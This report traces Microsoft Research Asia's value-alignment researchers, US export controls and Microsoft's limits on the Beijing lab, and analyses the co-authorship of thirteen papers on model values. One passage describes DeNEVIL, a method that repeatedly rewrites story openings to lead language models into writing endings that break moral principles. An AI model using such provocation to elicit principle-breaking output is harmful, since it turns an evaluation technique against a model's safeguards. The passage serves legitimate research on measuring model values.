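# Where Microsoft Research Asia's responsible-AI researchers went, 2022 to 2026

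## The lab and the people who studied AI values there

Microsoft Research Asia is Microsoft's research lab for the Asia-Pacific region. Its main site is in Beijing, and its research ranges from the fundamentals of computing to the effects of AI on society. Since 2023, a few of its researchers have published on which values appear in the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and how to change those values. Over the same period, US security policy made an American AI lab in China harder to defend, and Microsoft limited some of the lab's work and offered some employees in China jobs abroad. These changes might have led the values researchers to leave. Finding out whether they left, and whether policy was the reason, requires knowing who they were and what would count as evidence that a restriction pushed someone out.

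Microsoft (1998) announced the lab on 4 November 1998 under the name Microsoft Research, China. It was the company's second research lab abroad, and Microsoft planned to invest about $80 million in it over six years. The lab became Microsoft Research Asia in 2001, according to Microsoft's *Milestones*. It started with a dozen people, and at its tenth anniversary Microsoft counted 350 full-time employees and as many interns.

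The lab has since spread beyond mainland China. According to its *About us* page, it now has staff in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver. A researcher who left China may therefore still work for the lab, for example after transferring from Beijing to Vancouver.

The Social Computing Group, the most important team for this section, moved into AI values from data mining. In an older summary in Microsoft Research's *Social Computing (Asia)* (2015), the group describes itself as a data-mining team that modelled users, built recommendation systems and analysed emotions using records of behaviour on social platforms. In its newer description, the group lists value alignment first among its research areas, followed by AI safety, the evaluation of large models, copyright protection and computational sociology. Jing Yao, one of the group's researchers, made the same shift.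 Her 2020 and 2021 papers in Microsoft Research's list come from conferences on search, data and the web. By 2024 she was publishing with her colleagues Xiaoyuan Yi and Xing Xie on how to evaluate the values in a model's answers.

### What value alignment means

Value alignment means making a model's behaviour fit stated human values and measuring whether it does. Suppose a woman whose father has begun to need help at home asks a chatbot whether to take a better job in another city. One model replies that her career is hers to build and that she can hire a carer. Another suggests that she talk to her family first and look for a job closer to her father. Neither reply is factually wrong, but they weigh personal ambition and family duty differently. The woman is unlikely to notice this, because she sees only one of them.

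Researchers can measure a model's values by asking it many questions and scoring its replies against a list of values. They can then train the model until it scores as intended, and someone has to decide which values to aim for. A user in Seoul and a user in Chicago may want different advice about a father, for example.

The lab's main project on AI values is Value Compass, which covers what values AI has, what values it should adopt, and how to align it with values that differ between cultures and change over time. The project's twelve representative papers date from 2023 to 2025, and one of the latest is about the unintended harms of value-aligned models.

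The lab's work on value alignment belongs to a wider programme, Societal AI. In Microsoft Research's *Societal AI* (2023), the lab's staff set out ten research questions, which also cover fairness across cultures, the control of more autonomous systems, the future of work and regulation. They work on these with outside lawyers, psychologists and sociologists. The programme's lecture series began in November 2022 under the title "Responsible Artificial Intelligence", and eight lectures had taken place by the end of 2023.

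The end of 2023 is an early point to measure from. The oldest two of the twelve Value Compass papers were only months old then, and the researchers who wrote them were mostly known for other work.

### The staff at the end of 2023

"Responsible-AI researchers" here means lab staff who publish on the values, safety, robustness, privacy or fairness of AI models. Six of them matter most for the years that follow.

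Xing Xie is the senior figure. He joined in July 2001, and his team works on data mining, social computing and responsible AI, according to his Microsoft Research staff profile. The programme of an October 2022 workshop, Microsoft Research's *Responsible AI* (2022), lists him as a senior principal research manager. In January 2024 the lab called him a "senior principal researcher" in a Chinese article on his election as a fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery, Microsoft Research's *微软亚洲研究院资深首席研究员谢幸博士获选2023 ACM Fellow* (2024). By July 2024 he was a partner research manager.

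The evidence for the others is thinner. Yi received a doctorate from Tsinghua University in 2021 and, according to Microsoft Research's *Xiaoyuan Yi*, led the development there of Jiuge, a system that writes classical Chinese poetry. At the lab, Yi began working on bias and interpretability in generated text. Yao joined in July 2022 with a recent master's degree from Renmin University, according to Microsoft Research's *Jing Yao*. Both profiles give the title "Researcher", which may be a default label. Microsoft Research's *Fangzhao Wu* gives the same title for Wu, who works on the safety and privacy of language models, but the 2022 workshop programme lists him as a principal researcher.

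Jianxun Lian fits the definition most loosely. He studies recommender systems and AI agents with social skills, according to Microsoft Research's *Jianxun Lian*, and belongs with the values researchers chiefly because he works in the same group. Jindong Wang came from robust machine learning, the study of how to keep a model accurate when its inputs change. In a notice to prospective doctoral students, *Prof Jindong Wang is recruiting fully funded PhD students Fall 2026*, he says he worked at the lab from 2019 to 2024.

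| Name | Role (date of the evidence) | Research strand | Joined the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing Xie | Senior principal researcher (January 2024) | Data mining, social computing, responsible AI | July 2001 |
| Xiaoyuan Yi | Researcher (undated) | Responsible text generation, model values | By November 2022 |
| Jing Yao | Researcher (undated) | Trustworthy search and recommendation, model values | July 2022 |
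| Jianxun Lian | Principal researcher (2026) | Recommender systems, socially skilled agents | Year not stated |
| Fangzhao Wu | Principal researcher (October 2022) | Safety, privacy and copyright in language models | By October 2022 |
| Jindong Wang | Senior researcher (early 2024) | Robust machine learning, evaluation of language models | 2019 |

"By" marks the first dated event at which the person appears, so Yi and Wu may have joined a good deal earlier.

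Xie, Yi, Yao, Lian and Wu all belonged to the Social Computing Group, but Wang's membership is unconfirmed. In early 2024 his own site, *Jindong Wang*, listed him as a senior researcher at the lab's Beijing address and named no group, and his Microsoft Research profile is no more specific. Microsoft Research's *Machine Learning Area* (2016) describes a different team that worked on robust machine learning, as Wang did, and on privacy and the theory of trustworthy learning. But Wang chaired the third lecture in the responsible-AI series, in December 2022, and he and Xie both list among their work a 2023 survey on the evaluation of language models and a journal special issue on the same subject. He was at least a close collaborator of the Social Computing Group.

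The later counts depend on whether Wang was a member of the group. If he was, the group lost one of its six members when he moved to William & Mary, a public university in Virginia. If he was not, his move took away a collaborator but none of the group's five members.

Other people at the lab worked on responsible AI. Xiting Wang, a principal researcher, chaired the first lecture in the series, and Bin Zhu and Huishuai Zhang asked the speaker questions at the third. The lecture notes link them to the programme in late 2022 but don't establish where they worked a year later. The Machine Learning Area had privacy and robustness projects, which also suggests that the lab's responsible-AI staff extended beyond the Social Computing Group.

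Interns and visitors should be considered separately because their stays are meant to be temporary. Microsoft Research's *Research Intern for Social Computing Group* (2024) advertised two to four places in Beijing, in a group with about half a dozen permanent researchers. Another notice, Microsoft Research's *PM Intern for Social Computing Group*, was for one full-time intern to help run the Value Compass website and its demonstrations. Visiting scholars stay a little longer. A Renmin University associate professor's *CV* lists an internship with the group from June to September 2018 and a visit from November 2021 to April 2022, with Xie as mentor. This scholar would appear among the people around the group in early 2022 but not a year later, for reasons unrelated to US policy.

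A survey of alignment methods that the group published in 2024 has ten authors, but only three (Yi, Yao and Xie) are among the six staff above. A name that disappears from the group's papers may therefore belong to a student who graduated rather than a staff member who left.

### How to tell a push from an ordinary departure

Here, "curb" means a US rule, a limit that Microsoft set on the lab, or a job offer in another country. A researcher who left Beijing after 2022 may have gone because of a curb or for any of the usual reasons people change jobs. Four tests help separate these cases, though some are stronger than others.

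The most direct evidence of why a researcher left is their own account, such as a statement that the lab could no longer support their research. But people are polite about former employers, and a researcher with family in China and a new job in the United States has reason to keep politics out of a public announcement. Usually researchers give no reason, and their silence should count for very little either way.

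A curb can only have caused a researcher to leave if it came before the decision to leave, which is often made much earlier than the move. University hiring is slow, and a person who takes up a professorship in January has probably applied many months earlier. An offer from Microsoft in the spring may therefore look like the cause of a departure in the winter when the researcher had already applied for the new job. Showing that a curb came first proves little on its own, though, since almost everything that happened to these researchers after 2022 followed some curb.

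The third test is whether the rule or offer covered the person at all. Export controls, the US rules that restrict sending listed technology or help with it to certain countries, bear most directly on advanced chips and the people who work with them. A researcher who scores a chatbot's replies for signs of family duty may not work with the listed technology. Likewise, an offer to relocate one set of engineers is no evidence about a colleague who never received it. Policy can also act indirectly on a person whom no rule covers, who may watch others go, conclude that the lab has a poor future in Beijing, and start looking for another job. That effect is much harder to demonstrate, and without the person's own testimony it remains a guess.

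The last test is how often such researchers leave anyway. If, for illustration, each of the six has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in any given year and they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves within a year is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. Within two years it is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. A single departure is therefore close to what one should expect even with no curb. Three or more in the same year would be much less likely, with a probability of under 2 per cent.

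The true departure rate could well be higher than one in ten, since plenty of companies and universities want people who can build recommender systems and test language models. At one in five, the chance of three or more departures in a year rises to about 10 per cent, which is unusual but not damning. It is also doubtful that departures are independent in a team this small. If a manager leaves to start a company and takes two colleagues along, the team loses three people through what is in effect one decision.

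## The first limits on the Beijing lab, 2022 to January 2024

In these years, US export controls and Microsoft's own rules for staff in China limited what the Beijing lab could do. The text of the export controls is public, so anyone can check whether they covered researchers who study chatbots' values. Most of what outsiders know about Microsoft's rules comes from employees who spoke to reporters and from the company's short replies.

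### The chip rules

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, released a rule on advanced chips. It wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that it wanted to keep advanced computing from China's military and from the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The rule requires a US licence to send the fastest AI chips, or computers containing them, to China, and the bureau refuses most applications.

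The rule does not exempt American companies' own sites in China, so Microsoft would need a licence to send such chips to its lab in Beijing. The bureau promised to judge American-owned sites' applications for chip-making equipment case by case, but made no such promise for the chips. Chips that had reached Beijing before the rule could stay there, and companies could keep repairing them and updating their software.

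The new licence requirement depends on where the chips and the technical knowledge behind them go, and hardly at all on who uses them. US law normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export". The bureau left such cases out of the new China requirement, and its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) confirmed that licences would still be needed only for people from Iran, North Korea and Syria. A Chinese engineer who moved from Beijing to Seattle or Vancouver could therefore work with chip technology that Microsoft could not send to Beijing, which gave companies with a lab in China a legal reason to move people out from October 2022.

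The rule also restricts help by "US persons". The bureau's definition includes American citizens, permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and American companies with their foreign branches. Microsoft is a US person, and so is any American on the lab's staff. The restriction covers only approving, delivering or servicing equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, so it does not apply to research such as scoring a chatbot's reply to a question about an ageing father. The bureau expected the main clause on US persons to add about five licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the chips.

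A year later the bureau tightened the chip controls with a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023. It changed how it measures a chip's performance and extended the licence requirement to many countries besides China. It also gave a reason closer to the lab's own field, that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of advanced weapons. Neither rule put AI models themselves on the list of controlled items. A companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), adjusted the limits on US persons to make it easier for Americans to keep working for companies headquartered in the United States or closely allied countries.

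### Published research

US export controls cover technical information as well as goods, so publishing a research paper could in principle violate them. But the regulations exclude almost all public information. Under *§ 734.7 Published*, the controls don't apply to information once the public can obtain it without restriction, for example on a website or at an open conference.

The exemption applies even before publication, to a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that a researcher sends to an American or foreign co-author or reviewer, intending it to become public if a journal or conference accepts it. A professor in Virginia and a researcher in Beijing may therefore exchange drafts, test questions and scoring methods for a joint paper on model values.

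A second exemption covers the research itself. The Code of Federal Regulations, under the heading *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), defines fundamental research as science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. Company research can qualify. The company may review a paper before publication, but only to protect patents, with no more than a short delay, or to catch confidential information it supplied as the sponsor. In its *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the bureau adds that research meant for publication counts whether or not a journal accepts it.

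The chip rules did not change the exemptions for published information or fundamental research. The section on published information was amended in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and the wording of the section on fundamental research has not changed since June 2016.

The fundamental research exclusion lapses if a company decides to keep its results private, and it never covers controlled technology supplied for the research. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warns its staff in *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption* that the exclusion applies only to technical data, so it would not allow a restricted chip to be sent to China.

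Research that loses the exemption doesn't always need a licence. If Microsoft kept a test of chatbot values secret, the test would come back under the export rules, but Microsoft could in general still send it to China because it contains nothing about making chips. The main exception is for foreign organisations on the government's Entity List, since sending them any item under the export rules requires a licence. The 2022 rule widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese bodies already on the list, including the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii and four universities (Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University and the National University of Defense Technology). In October 2023 the bureau added 13 more entities, which it accused of developing large AI models and AI chips for defence.

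Even for these organisations, the licence requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) notice covers only items "subject to" the export regulations. Published work is not subject to them. A Microsoft researcher could lawfully write a public paper with a colleague at Harbin, but would need a licence to send that colleague the company's unpublished American software. US export law did not restrict joint papers on model values in these years, whoever the co-author was.

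### The Vancouver plan

On 10 June 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had begun seeking visas to move some of its best AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver. According to a JW Insights summary, *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada*, four people with knowledge of the plans told the newspaper they expected the move to affect 20 to 40 staff. A person close to Microsoft said fewer would move that year. Researchers called the move the "Vancouver Plan".

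Microsoft replied that the number was wrong, and Business2Community quotes the company as saying, "There is no 'so-called Vancouver Plan.'" Asia Times pointed out that Microsoft offered no number of its own. The company did confirm that it was opening a lab in Vancouver, organisationally aligned with Microsoft Research Asia, and that some of the staff would come from China, as TechNode reported in *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023). About a week later, the Beijing lab also denied that it was leaving China altogether, according to Pandaily's *Microsoft Research Asia Refutes Rumors of Relocating from China to Canada* (2023), though the *Financial Times* had reported a much smaller move.

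The reports give two motives for the move to Vancouver. One is the growing political tension between the United States and China. The other, according to Techcouver's *Microsoft's AI Researchers Move from China to Vancouver Amid Growing Tensions* (2023), is that Microsoft wanted to stop Chinese technology companies from hiring its researchers away. Each motive would lead Microsoft to move different people. Political tension most affects researchers who need restricted chips or the newest American models, while Chinese companies would bid for people who can improve their products. Among the responsible-AI researchers, Xing Xie and Jianxun Lian have backgrounds in data mining and recommender systems, so they seem more likely to get an offer from a rival than to be affected by US restrictions.

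The motives also overlap, because a rival's job offer is itself a security problem for anyone worried that the lab's researchers might leave for Chinese companies that work closely with the government. *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (Weise, Metz and McCabe, *New York Times*, 10 January 2024) described this as one of two hypothetical risks that people familiar with the debate over the lab had in mind. The other was that China might hack or infiltrate the lab.

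Twenty to 40 people would be 10 to 20 percent of the lab, which had 200 people according to Weise and colleagues. Around 2018 it had more than 200 scientists, besides more than 300 visiting scholars and students. A figure of 800 is also in circulation, but it comes from the number of Microsoft employees in China who were offered relocation in May 2024, not the size of the lab. Those offers went to 700 to 800 people, most of them in machine learning, according to the South China Morning Post (2024), citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

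The Vancouver move would then have involved between a tenth and a fifth of the lab. If Microsoft had chosen the names at random, it would have picked about one of the six responsible-AI researchers on average, so one transfer or none from that group would have been unremarkable.

### The limits reported in January 2024

Weise and colleagues reported that Microsoft's leaders, including chief executive Satya Nadella and president Brad Smith, had been debating the lab's future for at least a year. US officials had asked whether such a lab in Beijing was tenable. The Biden administration had also asked Microsoft about the lab privately while drafting a ban on new American investment in sensitive Chinese technology, a policy separate from the chip rules.

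Microsoft had meanwhile narrowed what the lab could do. It kept researchers in China off the small teams that had early access to GPT-4, which its partner OpenAI was developing. It restricted the lab's work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media (usually machine-made images, sound and video). It also refused to hire or work with students and researchers from universities affiliated with China's military. People with knowledge of the matter described the GPT-4 decision, and Microsoft itself described the others.

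The dates of these limits are uncertain. The article places the GPT-4 decision in "last fall", which in January 2024 would mean autumn 2023. But OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, so early access must have come before that, probably in autumn 2022. In that case, Microsoft denied its Beijing staff access at about the time the first chip rule appeared. The article gives no dates for the limits on technologies and universities, and some may be years older than the chip rules.

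All of these limits went beyond what the chip rules required. Several companies and trade groups commenting on the 2022 rule had predicted that firms unsure of its meaning would "over-comply" and give up lawful business. The bureau conceded in its 2023 rule on chip-making equipment that one part of the controls might have that effect. Legal caution probably explains only some of what Microsoft did, however. Former researchers at the lab helped found Megvii, whose facial-recognition technology went into China's surveillance network, so Microsoft also had a reputational reason to avoid the subject.

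Researchers who moved to Vancouver could freely use the computing power and the OpenAI systems they needed, two people told the *Times*, and Microsoft could send more staff there if it had to.

### The argument over closing the lab

Doubts about the lab began before the *Times* article. Less than four weeks after the first chip rule, the news site Protocol published *Microsoft helped build AI in China. Chinese AI helped build Microsoft*, which predicted that Microsoft could face hard decisions about the AI industry it had helped create in China. At a hearing on AI in September 2023, senators questioned Smith about Microsoft's ties to China.

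The day after the *Times* article appeared, Senator Josh Hawley called on Microsoft to shut the lab. "No American company should be partnering with China in any way on AI", he wrote, in a post that IBTimes UK reproduced in *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War*. Representative Mike Gallagher had also warned about working with China on technology, and according to Benzinga both men stressed that the Chinese government could use AI for harm. Hawley's objection to any partnership would apply to research on the values of chatbots as much as to research on face recognition.

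In Microsoft's reply, Smith told the *Times* that "guardrails and controls are critical, while engagement remains vital". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, praised the lab's work and denied that there had been any "discussion or advocacy" to close it. But the newspaper's sources said that the idea of shutting or moving the lab had come up, though they agreed that the leadership wanted to keep it. Bill Gates and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, also supported the lab.

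The lab's defenders inside the company pointed to its inventions and its people. Sales were a weaker reason to stay, since Smith had told the senators that China accounted for 1.5 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, or about $3.2 billion of that year's $212 billion. Neither executive's statement included what seems the best answer to Hawley, that closing the lab would have put some 200 trained researchers on the Beijing job market, where Chinese companies could hire them.

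The lab could still close. In *By 31 December 2024, will Microsoft announce that its AI Research Lab*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative invited forecasts on whether the company would shut or move it.

### Which limits could reach research on values

The test of whether a limit covered the person at all gives different answers for different limits.

| Limit | Set by | Could it reach research on values? |
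|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips | US government, 2022 and 2023 | Indirectly, through a shortage of computing power |
| Licences for help to chip factories | US government, 2022 and 2023 | No |
| Licences for dealings with listed universities | US government | Only where researchers share unpublished American material |
| No place on early GPT-4 teams | Microsoft, probably autumn 2022 | Yes, by delaying study of the model |
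| Quantum computing and facial recognition | Microsoft, undated | No |
| Synthetic media | Microsoft, undated | At the edges, for example in a study of biased image generators |
| No work with military-linked universities | Microsoft, undated | Yes, through interns and co-authors |

Chips matter less to this research than to most AI work. Questioning a model and scoring its answers takes modest hardware. Retraining it takes more chips, but far fewer than building it did. The lab could also keep the chips it had. The licence requirement applies to chips sent to China, so a researcher in Beijing who logs on to a computer in another country does not appear to need one, although Microsoft could forbid this.

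The exclusion from the GPT-4 teams affected the work more directly, because the Beijing researchers could not question the model, and so could not measure its values, before its release. After that, anyone who could use the public version could study it. How freely Beijing staff could use it is uncertain, since the *Times* described open access in Vancouver, which suggests that access in Beijing was tighter. They could always study models that anyone may download, which were weaker but which they could also retrain.

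The ban on military-linked universities is the limit most likely to show in the values papers' author lists, because many of the Social Computing Group's authors are students. Microsoft did not say which universities it meant. The four on the Entity List are the obvious candidates. Tsinghua and Renmin, where Xiaoyuan Yi and Jing Yao took their degrees, are not among the 28 listed bodies. If the ban began in this period, students from the four universities should appear on the group's earlier papers but not on later ones. If it is older, they should be missing throughout, and comparing authors before and after 2023 would not detect it.

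Microsoft's guardrails probably did not stop the lab from studying the values of AI systems. Microsoft said in the *Times* article that they kept the lab's researchers from "politically sensitive work", which, read literally, could have covered the whole subject. Whether a chatbot should put family duty above personal freedom is a political question in both Beijing and Washington, and what it should say about free speech is a more dangerous one. But all the subjects that Microsoft named were technologies. The lab also published its first Value Compass papers in 2023, while the company was limiting its work in other ways, and Microsoft is unlikely to have given a forbidden subject its own project page.

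## Who wrote the values papers together, 2023 to 2024

Microsoft's limits still allowed research on model values, and the lab's staff posted at least thirteen papers on the subject between August 2023 and December 2024. The author lists show who worked with whom during Jindong Wang's last two years at the lab. No published source has counted these collaborations, so the figures below are original counts from those lists.

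### Which papers count

A paper counts here as a values paper if it is mainly about measuring an AI model's values or aligning them with human ones, and at least one author was on the lab's staff. Papers on a model's cultural leanings, such as whether it answers questions about family duty as an average American would, also count because those leanings are part of its values, even if the authors don't use the word.

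Each paper is dated by its first preprint, the version posted online before a conference or journal accepts the work, and credited to the people listed on that version. Later versions often list more authors. *Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) had five authors when it was posted in June and a sixth, Ziang Xiao, by the 2025 conference. *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence*, a survey (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2024), had eight authors in December 2024 and has nine, with Ryu added, in its latest revision, from June 2026.

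Eleven of the thirteen papers appear on Xiaoyuan Yi's list, *Publications*, and Microsoft names eight of them among the representative papers of Value Compass. Jindong Wang wrote the other two, on culture, with Xing Xie. Because most of the set comes from Yi's list, it may be missing values papers that other employees wrote without Yi, which would make Yi's share a little too high.

The rule leaves out *ToViLaG* (2023), on harmful output from models that combine images and text, and a general survey on evaluating language models that Yi and Jindong Wang both worked on. It also leaves out *Negating Negatives* (2024) because that paper is about a method for training a model on examples of bad answers, not about a particular value. That choice is debatable, but including the paper would change the counts only slightly, putting Xie on 14 of 14 papers instead of 13 of 13, and Yi on 12 instead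 of 11.

### What the papers were about

The group first asked what a model should be aligned with. In *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (August 2023) sorted the goals of earlier work into three levels: doing what people ask, answering in ways people prefer, and following stated values. They favoured stated values, partly because the people who rate a model's answers contradict one another, and a model trained on their ratings has no principle to apply to an unfamiliar question. In *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023) surveyed existing AI ethics guidelines and called for a single shared framework.

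The next two papers tried to measure values. In *Denevil*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2023) objected to giving models moral questionnaires, because a model can know the approved answer and still behave otherwise, and because the questions may have been in its training data. Their method, DeNEVIL, starts from a principle such as "Don't discriminate based on nationality" and a short story in which someone breaks it. It cuts the story into an opening and an ending, and has the model write endings that break the principle. It then rewrites the opening to make the model more likely to write such endings without being asked, and repeats the cycle three times.

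This gave the team 2,397 story openings covering 522 principles. They tried them on 27 models and concluded that most were misaligned. Because the openings are built to provoke bad behaviour, the result shows what a model can be led to write but is a poor guide to how often it does so in ordinary use. The team also trained another model to write a tailored instruction for each opening, which made the answers fit the principles better.

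Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes security, achievement and hedonism. They took 2,500 questions written to elicit unsafe answers from models, with two answers to each, and scored each answer on all ten values as supporting the value (+1), opposing it (−1) or unrelated to it (0). They had GPT-4 score each answer five times with different instructions and kept the majority score. Where the five runs disagreed too much, three annotators with master's degrees in psychology made the final decision.

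The answers often showed achievement, security and conformity and rarely hedonism, which is unsurprising because the questions included one about the price of a hitman. They are weaker evidence of how a model would advise a woman torn between a job and her father. The annotators agreed with one another much more when they corrected GPT-4's marks than when they started from scratch. The team took this as a sign that the marks were good, but people who see the same suggested answer tend to agree whether or not it is right.

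Several 2024 papers addressed weaknesses in such tests. Jiang and colleagues dealt with tests that go stale because the questions leak into training data or become too easy for newer models. Their program writes new questions to suit each model it tests, giving harder ones to stronger models. Yao, Yi and Xie (2024), in *CLAVE*, worked on the automatic judge that decides which values an answer expresses, and which must apply a new definition of a value after only a few labelled examples. Biedma and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, looked for values peculiar to language models instead of starting from a list made for people. *CDEval*, a benchmark for the cultural leanings of models, appeared at a 2024 workshop, but the author index CSAuthors dates the preprint to 2023.

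Other papers were about changing a model's values. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Essence and Prospect*, surveyed the methods and gave a formal definition of misalignment. Let U_H(y) be how much a person values a reply y, and U_A(y) how much the model does. For a pair of replies y₁ and y₂, misalignment is the average of

|[U_H(y₁) − U_H(y₂)] − [U_A(y₁) − U_A(y₂)]|

over all pairs. If the woman rates the reply about family three points above the reply about her career, and the model rates it only one point above, the gap for that pair is two. The formula needs someone to supply U_H, and so leaves open whose values to use.

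Jindong Wang's two papers addressed that question through culture. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) used answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll, to correct models that lean towards the cultures behind English-language text. In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) had several copies of a language model talk to one another to produce cultural training data, which is cheaper than collecting it from people. *Embedding an Ethical Mind* (2024) applied value alignment to programs that turn text into images. The superalignment survey by Kim and colleagues, which covers the alignment of a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, fits the rule most loosely of the thirteen.

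### The authors

Six different people named Wang appear on these papers, so full names are necessary.

| First posted | Paper | Authors | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* | Jing Yao, Xiaoyuan Yi, Xiting Wang, Jindong Wang, Xing Xie | The lab |
| 2023 | *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* | Xiaoyuan Yi, with Jing Yao, Xiting Wang and Xing Xie | The lab, possibly Renmin |
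| October 2023 | *Denevil* | Shitong Duan, Xiaoyuan Yi, Peng Zhang, Tun Lu, Xing Xie, Ning Gu | The lab, Fudan |
| November 2023 | *Value FULCRA* | Jing Yao, Xiaoyuan Yi, Xiting Wang, Yifan Gong, Xing Xie | The lab, Renmin |
| 2023 | *CDEval* | Yuhang Wang, Yanxu Zhu, Chao Kong, Shuyu Wei, Xiaoyuan Yi, Xing Xie, Jitao Sang | The lab; Yi's list gives none for the others |
| February 2024 | *CultureLLM* | Cheng Li, Mengzhuo Chen, Jindong Wang, Sunayana Sitaram, Xing Xie | Microsoft Research, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
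| March 2024 | *On the Essence and Prospect* | Xinpeng Wang and Shitong Duan, with Shanlin Zhou, Zhihua Wei, Peng Zhang, Dongkuan Xu and Maosong Sun, and from the lab Xiaoyuan Yi, Jing Yao and Xing Xie | The lab, Tongji, Fudan, Tsinghua, North Carolina State |
| April 2024 | *Beyond Human Norms* | Pablo Biedma, Xiaoyuan Yi, Linus Huang, Maosong Sun, Xing Xie | The lab, Tsinghua, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
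| May 2024 | *CulturePark* | Cheng Li, Damien Teney, Linyi Yang, Qingsong Wen, Xing Xie, Jindong Wang | Microsoft Research, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Idiap, Westlake, Squirrel AI, William & Mary |
| June 2024 | *Raising the Bar* | Han Jiang, Xiaoyuan Yi, Zhihua Wei, Shu Wang, Xing Xie | The lab, Tongji, University of California, Los Angeles |
| July 2024 | *CLAVE* | Jing Yao, Xiaoyuan Yi, Xing Xie | The lab |
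| By October 2024 | *Embedding an Ethical Mind* | Xingqi Wang, Xiaoyuan Yi, Xing Xie, Jia Jia | The lab; Yi's list gives none for the others |
| December 2024 | *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* | HyunJin Kim, with Muhua Huang, Shitong Duan and JinYeong Bak, and from the lab Xiaoyuan Yi, Jing Yao, Jianxun Lian and Xing Xie | The lab, Sungkyunkwan, Chicago, Fudan |

An affiliation is a rough guide to where someone worked. *CulturePark* lists Jindong Wang at William & Mary, with a footnote that he did the work at the lab, and authors can update their affiliations whenever they post a new version. Xiting Wang, who chaired the first of the lab's responsible-AI lectures, listed the lab as an affiliation in August 2023 and Renmin University in November. That move came before the *New York Times* reported Microsoft's debate over the lab, and well before the relocation offers of May 2024.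 The collaboration continued after the move, as the November paper was written with Yao, Yi and Xie.

### Counting ties

A co-authorship network links any two people who have written a paper together. This section covers how many co-authors each person has, what share of the papers each person is on, which institutions they come from, and whether removing one person splits the network into separate pieces.

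Counting raw ties gives too much weight to papers with long author lists, because a paper with n authors creates n(n − 1)/2 ties. *CLAVE* has three authors and creates three ties, between Yao and Yi, Yao and Xie, and Yi and Xie. The survey *On the Essence and Prospect* has ten authors and creates 45, but it clearly didn't involve fifteen times as much collaboration. Three coauthors probably talk every week, whereas some of the ten may never have met.

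The usual correction gives each tie from a paper with n authors a weight of 1/(n − 1), so a tie from *CLAVE* weighs a half and a tie from the survey weighs a ninth. Each author's ties then add up to one per paper, regardless of the number of authors. In total, *CLAVE* contributes 1.5 and the survey 5, which is a more believable ratio.

The thirteen papers have 36 authors and 147 distinct co-author ties. The survey alone accounts for 45 of those ties (31 per cent) but only 14 per cent of their total weight.

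| Author | Papers (of 13) | Share of papers | Ties | Weighted tie to Xie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing Xie | 13 | 100% | 35 | n/a |
| Xiaoyuan Yi | 11 | 85% | 29 | 2.79 |
| Jing Yao | 6 | 46% | 16 | 1.59 |
| Xiting Wang | 3 | 23% | 5 | 0.83 |
| Jindong Wang | 3 | 23% | 10 | 0.70 |
| Shitong Duan | 3 | 23% | 15 | 0.45 |
| Jianxun Lian | 1 | 8% | 7 | 0.14 |
| Fangzhao Wu | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When the ties are unweighted, Duan, an intern from Fudan, appears almost as well connected as Yao, who was on twice as many papers. Lian has more ties than Xiting Wang because of a single paper with eight authors.

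### A small core and many visitors

Xie is on all thirteen papers and Yi is on eleven. Every paper with Yao also includes both of them. Nobody else is on more than three. Of the six responsible-AI researchers described earlier, Lian is on one paper and Wu is on none. Wu had written with Yi and Xie in 2022, on chatty recommendations, so the absence probably reflects a different research interest rather than a quarrel or a departure.

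Xie may have been less involved in the daily work than his name on every paper suggests. He is listed last on nine of them, the position this field usually gives the senior person, and a manager can be listed for guidance or funding as well as for daily work. Yi's role is clearer. His publication list marks the papers for which he was corresponding author or supervised the work, including eight of his eleven values papers. If Yi had left, most of the students would probably have lost their supervisor.

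Students and other outsiders did much of the writing. Yao is first author of three papers and Yi of one. The other nine have first authors from outside the lab's known staff. Duan, Han Jiang and Cheng Li were interns at the lab when they did the work, and Kim was a doctoral student at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. Of the 36 authors, 26 appear on only one paper, so whether the group broke up can be judged only from the few who appear on more than one.

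Fudan and Tongji, both in Shanghai, supplied the most co-authors, with four each. Fudan is on three papers and Tongji on two. Tsinghua is also on two, both through Maosong Sun, who had been writing papers on machine-generated poetry with Yi since 2017. Sun's tie was to Yi more than to the lab, and would probably have continued if Yi had changed employers. Cheng Li and Mengzhuo Chen came from the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The only co-author from Renmin was Xiting Wang, a former colleague rather than a student.

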